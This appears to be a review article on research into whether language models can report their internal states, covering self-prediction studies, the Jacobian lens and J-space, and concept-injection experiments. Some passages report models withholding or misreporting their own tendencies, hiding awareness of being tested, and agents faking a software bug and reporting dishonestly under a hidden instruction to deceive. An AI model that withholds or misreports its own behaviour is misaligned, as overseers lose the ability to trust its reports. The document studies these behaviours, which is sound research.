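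These ratings are a mild form of confabulation. The model's internal states influence the number it gives, but the number doesn't measure the state the model was asked to rate. It is unclear whether better questioning would help, because the researchers used only one wording for each state and one scale, and they didn't let the models reason before answering. The design also doesn't rule out withholding, since a model that learned in training to give cheerful ratings could produce the same upward drift.

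### Checks for withholding and for a bottleneck in reporting

Blandfort and Pawar tried much harder to rule out withholding, though they used no probes. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) reports how well models predict their own behaviour on nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking rules. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. It measures this separately for subjects such as law or physics, and the model has to predict in which subjects it will give way more often. A correlation of 1 between predictions and behaviour would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

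Models' self-reports predicted their own behaviour with a score of 0.04 when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When models were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' self-reports scored 0.35, and the average of other models' actual behaviour scored 0.53. The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not detectably better than those of smaller models.

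Song and colleagues had applied a similar check in their grammar experiment, comparing each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of closely related models, including copies that differed only in their random starting point. A model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to the other models. In both studies, the answers contain real information, but none that only the model itself could have supplied.

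Models might of course know more about themselves than they are willing to admit. On one test of misuse under pressure, every model answered that it would never do the forbidden thing, whatever the circumstances. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways around this:

- In a list experiment, the model sees several behaviours and reports only how many of them it would do. Comparing the totals with and without the sensitive item gives its rate, and the model never has to admit to anything. Across six models and four tests, the average correlation was 0.00, with a range of uncertainty from −0.09 to 0.10.
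- Slang, along with a remark that models do this all the time, broke one model's flat denial and produced a correlation of about 0.47. The same prompt gave denial or noise from the other models.
- Promises of anonymity and questions in the third person left the denials in place.
- Choosing which of two situations would lead to more of the behaviour worked better than stating a rate, with an average of 0.22 against 0.04.

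So the models do withhold some information, and the forced choice recovers part of it. Models are also biased in their own favour when they talk about themselves. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower when the question was about "you" than when it was about AI agents in general. But a model that withholds out of habit might not respond to a promise of anonymity, and one that recognizes a list experiment could adjust its count. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

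The researchers also looked for a bottleneck at the reporting stage, where the model has the information but reports it wrongly. Models gave much the same answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so random noise isn't the cause. On the test about abandoning correct answers, however, some models rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave way most. When the researchers used a simple procedure that learned from other data whether to reverse a model's answers, the correlation for one kind of forced choice rose from 0.23 to 0.35.

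A reversed answer still contains information, but a supervisor can use it only if they know which models to read backwards. Such answers are an exception, though. When the researchers applied the same correction to all their methods on seven tests, the average for nearly every method fell.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that most self-predictions fail because a model's tendency across hundreds of situations may not be represented in any single run. A run may still contain a good deal of information about the answer the model is about to give. This fits their results from training Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next answer. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its reports about its general tendencies stayed as poor as before. If this explanation is right, these tendencies are absent from the activations, so better questions or a richer vocabulary wouldn't help the model report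 them.

The researchers propose testing this by training a probe on an open model's activations to predict how often the model will misbehave in each kind of situation. The probe would have to predict better than the average behaviour of other models does, because otherwise it might only be detecting how difficult or tempting the situation is. If it succeeded where the model's own predictions failed, the activations would contain information missing from the model's report, and the remaining tests would be worth running.

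## Information that guides behaviour but not report

The probes described so far each look for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead isolated the part of an activation that a model is ready to put into words, whatever the subject, and then tested what the rest of the activation does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the paper in July 2026, and most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

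The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain consists largely of specialized processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. A person becomes aware of something when her brain broadcasts it to many of these processors at once, including the ones for speech. She can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes. Well-practised activities can carry on without the broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in language models, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

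### How the Jacobian lens works

After its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of weights, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Putting an activation from a middle layer straight into that table often gives nonsense, because the remaining layers would still have changed it. The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers would do on average:

1. Run the model on a text and save the activation h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t.
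2. Calculate how much a tiny change to each number in that activation would change each number in the final activation, both at position t and at every later position t′. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian.
3. Do the same for 1,000 texts and average the tables. This leaves a single table, J(ℓ), for each layer.

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over all texts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

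To read a new activation h, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and let the model's own last step turn the result into words:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging in step 3 separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect limited to one kind of text. For example, the internal state that leads a model to begin a letter with "Dear Sir" greatly raises the score of "Dear" at one point in the letter but probably does little for that word anywhere else, so the average would contain almost none of the effect. The patterns that survive averaging tend to raise the score of their word across many subjects. Gurnee and colleagues call them *verbalizable*, meaning that the model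 could say the word if the occasion arose.

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". Older methods often miss such intermediate steps. The *logit lens* applies W_U directly to the middle layers and gives mostly noise in the earlier ones. The *tuned lens* learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip to the answer. For a question that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first.

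### The J-space and the swap

The lens gives each token its own direction in the activations, called its *lens vector*. A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so enough lens vectors added together could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as only what a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can reproduce when added in positive amounts.

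They arrived at 25 by adding lens vectors one at a time to an approximation of an activation, until the next vector improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It had meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers showed the word the model was about to write.

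Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. While Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list was of animals, nearly all of them were in the J-space after the first few items, including animals the model hadn't reached yet, so it was evidently representing the category.

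To find out whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers swap one concept for another. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the "Soccer" vector and 1 unit of the "Rugby" vector. The swap turns these into 1 and 5 and leaves everything else in the activation alone:

h(new) = h + V · (σ(c) − c)

V holds the two lens vectors, c holds their amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. In this example σ(c) − c is (−4, +4), so the swap removes 4 units of "Soccer" and adds 4 units of "Rugby". When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer" before such a swap and "Rugby" after it.

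Swaps also change answers that don't mention the swapped concept. When "ant" replaced "spider", the model answered that the web-spinning animal has 6 legs. On 50 questions with an unspoken step of this kind, swapping that step produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers themselves, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap works only because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8".

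### Splitting a concept in two

These swaps show that the J-space can change a report, but other parts of the activation might change it just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues needed to represent each concept without using the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, saved the activation just before the reply and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a J-space part, made up of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder.

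The experiment in which the model thinks of something and names it was repeated, with only one part swapped at a time and every swap scaled to the same size. Before the swap, the new item was never among the model's ten most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | (not part of the split) | 88% |
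| The J-space part of each concept | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | About 93% | 5% |

The last column counts how often the new item became a likely answer, which is a weaker result than making the model say it, but the gap between 59% and 5% is still very large. Even the 5% depended on the J-space. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens vectors at their original strength in every layer, so that the remainder could not bring the concept back into the J-space.

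Part of this result follows from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so the directions it leaves out ought to affect words less. A second experiment is more convincing because the model's answer wasn't the name of the swapped concept. The researchers built probes for unspoken steps, such as "China" in a question that only hints at the country, and split these in the same way. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the one that fit the new concept on 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. The remainder therefore affected reasoning, but again mostly through the J-space, since the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens vectors fixed.

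The 6–7% figure makes the J-space part sound smaller than it is. For a single vector, the share of variance is a share of squared length, so a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole. Variance is also a poor measure of information. Suppose one number in an activation is +1 for Spanish text and −1 for French, while another is either +10 or −10 for reasons that don't affect the output. If both values of each number are equally common, the first number has about 1% of the variance but all the information about the language.

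### Spanish text and French answers

If the J-space works like the workspace in the theory, a model should need it to talk about a property of a text but not to use that property in a routine way. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages, each in a language that was obvious but that the passage never named. They gave the model several tasks and, across the words of the question, swapped the lens vector for the passage's language with the one for another language. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

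| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

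Over the eight passages, the model's answers to the first three kinds of question followed the swap on essentially every trial, while its output on the last two tasks hardly changed. The model called the language French but kept writing in Spanish, so it must have been getting the language for its writing from somewhere other than the part the researchers had changed.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all the tasks, including the two that the swap didn't affect. A concept can therefore be in the J-space without the task depending on it, just as a probe can read a property that the model doesn't use.

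The model detected the French sentence even when the rest of the passage was also labelled French in its J-space. This suggests a split closer to one between discrimination (detecting that two stretches of text differ) and naming (saying which language they are in) than to a simple one between words and actions, since "Yes, the passage switches language" is also a statement about the text.

The swap covered only the question, so the model could still get the language from the Spanish words in the passage through attention as it wrote. The tasks may therefore differ in where they get the language from, rather than in the kind of representation they use. The researchers also had to alter the model to make its statement and its behaviour disagree, since both would otherwise have indicated Spanish.

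Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's main contents by deleting the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find the odd one out about as well as before. When the deletion covered the widest band, the model failed almost all the questions that required an unspoken step. The deletion harmed its performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, apparently because writing the steps down meant it didn't have to hold them in the J-space.

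The same deletion, over fewer layers, changed how models describe experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally writes about feelings and sensations, but after the deletion it described its own processing in flat, mechanical terms. Its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as that of someone waiting by the phone for bad news, also became flat. Experiential language therefore depends on the J-space whether the model is describing itself or someone else, so this result gives no particular reason to think that the model's descriptions of itself are accurate.

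### Contents the model could state but doesn't

A concept can also be in the J-space, available for the model to say, and still go unsaid. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it liked less. Right after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an internal objection that the model doesn't voice. Since the model has a word for the objection, the distinction is unmentioned or withheld rather than inexpressible. The paper also reports audits in which the lens revealed an unspoken awareness of being tested.

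If the same representations serve both speech and silent reasoning, changing what a model would say if someone asked should also change what it does when nobody asks. To test this, the researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles. They didn't train it on the tasks themselves. They then tested the model, without interruptions, on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real. Deleting 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the same deletion left the untrained model at 0.25.

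In a second test, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. The training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and the deletion raised it only to 0.23. This test supports the explanation less clearly because the deletion also made the untrained model do worse on it. Together, the two tests suggest that the J-space affects how a model acts as well as what it says, at least when the action requires some thought.

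### Line lengths the model uses without stating them

Text with line breaks at a fixed width requires a kind of counting. To continue it in the same format, a model has to end each line at about the same column. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 three tasks with 11 such passages. For one of them, they got these results:

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Normal result | After swapping the forties for the sixties |
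|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Lines break at about the right column | No change |
| State the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other passages gave much the same pattern. This time the swap covered every position, so the model couldn't get round it by looking back at an unchanged part of the text. (A perfect swap would have turned 46 into 66.)

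While the model continues the passage, the length of the line guides its behaviour, but no number appears in the J-space. When someone asks about the length in the same passage, the number appears there and the model states it. Someone who saw only the first task might wrongly conclude that the model acts on information it can't express. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain describe the result as the same information "passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand".

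That description assumes that the number in the answer comes from the count that guides the line breaks, which the experiment doesn't establish. The model may instead work out the length separately when asked. Similarly, a person writing by hand starts a new line at the margin without counting letters. If asked how many letters fit on a line, she can count them and answer correctly, even though she didn't use that count when writing.

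Researchers could test whether the same internal state determines both the line breaks and the line length the model states. They would change the count outside the J-space that guides the line breaks and check whether the stated number changes with it. If it didn't, the model could still state the line's length, but its answer would be weak evidence that it can report the state that controls its line breaks.

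The lens is unlikely to have simply missed a number that was in the J-space all along, because it detected the line lengths when the model had to state them, and swapping them changed the answers. The lens does have trouble with small numbers, though. In a separate experiment, swapping one concept for another changed the answer as expected in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 trials with number words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent small numbers in a way that doesn't match the lens vectors for the number words.

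The results for grammar were similar. When the model had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. The researchers found the same pattern for tense, British spelling and tone.

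The J-space can lack a label for something the model has encoded about the text, and it can also contain a label that contradicts what the model has encoded. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python brought "python" into the J-space, but barely changed the output of a probe for the programming language that read only the rest of the activation. Real Python code did change the probe's output.

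Gurnee and colleagues compare the line-length result with *blindsight*, in which damage leaves part of a person's visual field blind. People with blindsight can guess where an object is in that area better than chance, yet they report no awareness of seeing it. In both cases information affects behaviour without reaching the process that produces reports. The cases differ in that asking the model about line length is enough to bring it into the J-space, whereas asking a patient about an object doesn't restore her sight. Blindsight isn't a vocabulary problem either, since the patient knows the words "left" and "right" and reveals what her visual system has picked up by choosing between them.

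### Is everything outside the J-space inexpressible?

Even if the J-space contains what a model can report and accounts for at most 10% of the variance, it doesn't follow that the model can't express the other 90%. In one task, the model used information about line length that was outside the J-space, and in the next task it could report the line length. The argument also treats variance as a measure of meaning, among other flaws.

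The lens has vectors only for single tokens, but many ordinary words consist of several, so it shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it, then used the average activation at that point to make a vector for the word. On 126 questions whose unspoken step was a word of one to four tokens, the original lens did much worse with longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" using the template lens changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The original lens couldn't do this because it has vectors only for fragments of the names, such as "tch" and "beeth".

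Another extension, the *oracle lens*, uses trained models to describe an activation in short phrases. At one point in a faulty program, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which was the bug. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in activations from Haiku 4.5. That figure isn't comparable with the 10%, because it comes from a different model and the researchers first rescaled the activations. The extensions show that content with no single-token name may still fit into a phrase, but not that the model itself would produce that phrase if asked. One fault of the template lens is that it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

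Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a very large set of features, and checked how closely each feature matched a few lens vectors. Excluding features that merely trigger the next word, only about 15% belonged to the J-space, even in the layers with the most matches. Features far from the J-space included one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and one for the variable in a loop that counts down. These features can be described in plain English, but nobody has tested whether the model could describe its own state this way while one of them is active.

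The first step of a mental calculation is a better candidate for something a model can't report. While Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 42 for 63 makes the top answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 instead makes it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, so the effect of 63 depends on which step it replaces. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has essentially no effect. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result entering.

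This resembles the way people tell male faces from female ones, in that they can name the result but can't observe the process. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. The account was a confabulation, probably because the model lacked access to the steps, since the steps of an addition are easy to put into words. To establish that the model can't report them, a researcher would have to change one of the steps and show that the model's description stays the same, even when she offers it the right description among several options.

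### Limits, commentaries and a partial replication

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their work. The lens gives a bag of words without the relations between them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The early layers may contain nothing the model could say, or the lens may fail to read them. The researchers also don't know what brings a piece of information into the J-space.

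They also cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space. They suggest defining a task as automatic for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space trivially true. The claim was informative for continuing a text, which people would have called automatic beforehand, but it is less so for answering multiple-choice questions, which most people find rather effortful.

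Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from the workspace, which it may only approximate, in one of three commentaries invited by Anthropic (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The workspace might have a single representation for dogs where the lens has separate vectors for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", and it might include concepts such as a dog as the one doing the biting. Content outside the J-space could then still be in the workspace and available for report, which is another reason not to assume that the model can't express the rest of the activation in words.

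They find strong evidence that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these representations form a single system. The lens picks out vectors that strongly influence later words, so it isn't surprising that those vectors have wide effects inside the model. Each vector might produce its effects by a separate route.

Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They also point out that a transformer, unlike the brain, has no loops that let activity sustain itself, and that the first draft of the paper had no evidence of *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing switch that occurs in the brain when a person becomes aware of something. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early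 layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins to have content, it usually settled close to one country or the other.

The two neuroscientists also proposed tests that psychologists use to separate conscious from unconscious processing in people. One of these asks a person to avoid an answer that has been suggested to her. The researchers adapted it for the model using sentences that imply a concept, such as one that implies France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They deleted the lens vector for the implied concept in the first layers where the J-space has content. The model could still name the implied country when asked to, but when asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it wrongly gave the implied one about five times as often as before. In those layers, then, the model needs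 the J-space to avoid a word but not to say it. Deleting the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say the word in either task.

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He finds the evidence for a kind of working memory in the model overwhelming, and suggests why some information might stay out of it. If only one mechanism produces a piece of information and only one other uses it, the two don't need a shared format. A count used only to place line breaks would be an example.

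Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens built from only 25 texts. Swaps changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but weakly. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind was moderately successful at bringing the concept into the J-space. Experiments with other languages and misspelled words worked, but those with rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker than Claude.

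When Qwen answered questions that depend on an unspoken intermediate fact, swapping the vector for the final answer always worked better than swapping the vector for that fact. This is a problem for the claim that the model reasons through the intermediate fact, since swapping it may work only because its vector is similar to the answer's, as with "France" and "Paris". Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to show which explanation is right. Gurnee and colleagues distinguished the two explanations in Sonnet 4.5 by showing that the two swaps took effect at different depths in the model.

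The replications that Nanda lists don't include the Spanish experiment, which used 8 passages, or the line-length experiment, which used 11. Anthropic has released its code and prompts, so other researchers could repeat both experiments on an open model. They could also look inside that model for the count that guides the line breaks and change it directly.

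## Noticing an internal change without identifying it

A model's report about its own state is usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. It is easier to check when an experimenter has altered the model's activations, because she knows what she changed. In a J-space swap, she changes a concept and observes the effect on the model's answers. In concept injection, she adds the activation pattern of a known concept while the model is running, then asks the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what it is.

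### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. For the word "lightning", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Save the activation at one layer just before the model's reply to "Tell me about lightning" and subtract the average for many other words, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their concepts. The remaining pattern, v, stands mostly for lightning.
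2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. From just before that question until the end of the reply, add v to the activations at the same layer, multiplied by a strength s.
4. Repeat the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

h(new) = h + s · v

The conversation never mentions lightning, but the injection could push the word into the model's reply, and the model could then identify the concept by reading what it had already written. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if it made sense, claimed an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly.

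Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best layer and injection strength. None of the standard models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Versions trained only to predict text claimed injections fairly often, but were no more accurate than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study of open models, also finds that the ability comes from the later stages of training.

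Success in Opus 4.1 peaked sharply at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Weaker injections usually went unnoticed. Stronger ones took over the reply. When injected with "dust", for example, the model reported a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes began to deny noticing anything, wrote the injected word (such as "amphitheaters") mid-denial, and only then claimed to detect it. In another case, the concept "ocean" was clearly affecting what the model wrote, but the model denied the injection and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

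### Detection without the right name

Lindsey's 20% counts only replies that get both parts right, so it can't show how often a model notices an injection without knowing what it is. Random directions give a first hint, but they had to be much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. The model still named things, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Lindsey suspects that it made up these names, although it may have detected the change.

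Researchers have since repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the more effective settings, Qwen reported an injection in 30% to 60% of trials and never reported one when there was none. But it often named the wrong concept, very often "apple". When the injection was of moderate strength and in an early layer, "apple" made up more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses. The word is probably Qwen's default guess, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. That explanation works less well for Llama, which almost never answers "apple" to the same request, although "apple" made up 21% of its wrong guesses. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) credits Lederman and Mahowald with the argument that models detect injections in a content-agnostic way, meaning that they register that something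 is abnormal without reliably identifying it.

The timing of Qwen's answers also separates detecting an injection from naming the concept. The first token often determined whether Qwen claimed an injection. Wrong names came about 12 words into the reply. Right names came after about 15 words when the injection was in the earliest layer tested, and after about 43 words when it was in a somewhat later layer. Qwen may need time to work out the concept. Alternatively, because the injection continues while Qwen writes, a longer reply may give it more chances to make Qwen write the right word. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers, so correct naming at those layers depends partly on continued injection.

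A person in the tip-of-the-nose state also senses something they can't name, but they usually know that the name is missing. Qwen gives a name anyway, so its answer is a confabulation even when it really has detected something.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) scored detection and naming separately in six models that accept pictures. They showed each model a plain grey image and asked what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was, in one word. Adding a concept to a model's activations can make it say the word without noticing anything, so for comparison the researchers repeated the same injections with a prompt that didn't mention injected thoughts and asked for the first word that came to mind.

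| Model | Claims an injection | Claims one for a random direction | Names the exact concept | Says it as the first word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 45% | 0% | 31% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28% | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 9% | 3% | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 21% | 5% | Did not follow the prompt |

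Only Gemma named concepts more often when the question was about injected thoughts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models, because a name in the fourth column counts only if the model also claims an injection and doesn't report seeing the concept in the image. The first condition matters for Qwen3.5-4B, which hardly ever claims an injection. It doesn't explain the result for Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave the exact name in only about one in twenty of the trials where it claimed an injection.

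The number of possible names can't explain why Qwen3-VL-8B failed to name some of the concepts whose injection it detected, although a long list of names does lower scores on smell identification even when the sense of smell is perfectly good. If the model detected injections by finding that a particular concept was far too active, wrong concepts would almost always have to stay below the level that triggers a claim, or the model would raise false alarms. It raised none in 151 trials without an injection. Nearly all its detections would therefore have come with the right name, however many names there were to choose from. They didn't, so something other than the identity of the concept must have triggered the claims. It could be a sign that the activations are abnormal or a general push towards the answer "yes".

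A model can also name an injected word without detecting the injection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluator wrote the start of the model's reply, including the statement that it detects an injected thought, and stopped just before the name. The injected word was then the most likely next token in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. Neither model had to notice the injection to produce this result, because injections of this kind make the injected word more likely.

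### Does injection just make models say yes?

If an injection raises the score a model gives to "yes" as its next token regardless of the question, the model will report injected thoughts more often without having detected any. Once it has said "yes", the same injection can lead it to name the injected concept. Together, these two effects could look convincingly like the model detecting and identifying an injected thought.

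Lindsey checked whether injecting concepts makes Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" in general by asking it unrelated questions to which the right answer is "no". The model did not say "yes" more often. However, *Introspection or entropy?* reports on the score that models give to "yes", not just their answers, and finds that injections in open models raise this score for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a shift of this sort entirely explains the increase in "yes" when the question is about injected thoughts.

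Both kinds of result can be right, because a count of answers may miss a shift in the scores. Suppose a model says "yes" 1% of the time when asked about injected thoughts and 0.01% of the time when asked whether the Earth is flat. If an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 in both cases, the first figure rises to about 17% and the second only to 0.2%. The experimenter would see a success rate close to Lindsey's and almost no "yes" answers to the control question. Experimenters should either choose control questions that the model is about as unsure of as the question about injected thoughts, or compare the scores.

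The replication in the two large models did both to some extent. The researchers asked 20 unrelated questions in 15,000 trials per model. Qwen still answered "yes" less than 3% of the time to most of the questions it normally answered with "no". The exception was whether it had a special interest in fruits, at 23%, which fits its bias towards apples. Readings from Qwen's intermediate layers were more informative. Injections mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" unchanged or lowered it for the unrelated questions, but raised it at least a millionfold for the question about injected thoughts, even in trials where Qwen went on to deny any injection. These readings come from the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, so the size of the increase means little. The difference between the two kinds of question is still good evidence that injections don't generally push this model towards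 "yes". It also suggests that in some trials Qwen had registered something that its denial left out.

However, questions more like the original did produce false claims. While injecting a concept into each model, the researchers showed it a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. For injections in many layers, the model answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Perhaps it detected something abnormal in its own activations and attributed it to the only injection under discussion, or perhaps injections make models agree with any claim about injected thoughts. With an injection, Qwen answered "yes" up to 16% of the time when asked whether a politician was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, compared with 0% without one.

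The prompt's wording also affects false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports none across a variety of prompts, and Gemma-3-27B raised three in 972 trials with the standard prompt of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. With one paraphrase of that prompt, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although the researchers had injected nothing. The reported thoughts were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

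### Asking where instead of whether

A push towards answering "yes" can't help a model identify which of ten places an experimenter has altered. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B read ten ordinary sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while researchers injected a concept into one of them. The researchers supplied the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected something, and the model filled in the sentence number. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% from guessing. When the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection 83% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing.

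A model whose "yes" answers were no evidence that it had detected an injection could still locate one and judge its relative strength. Neither task requires the model to know which concept the researchers injected. These results held only for injections in the first few layers. When the injection came in the middle of the model, its accuracy at locating the injection fell to chance or below. The researchers think later injections leave too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

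Because the model had to choose a sentence, this test says nothing about false alarms. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the answer "none". Their prompt contained ten labelled tokens, and they injected a concept at one of them or at none. They took the model's answer from the scores for its first token, so it couldn't pick up clues from its own writing. These are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens:

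| Model | Names the right position | Says "none" when there is no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10% accuracy. Results varied a good deal around the averages. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly said "none" only 13% of the time. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so results for a typical concept would be worse.

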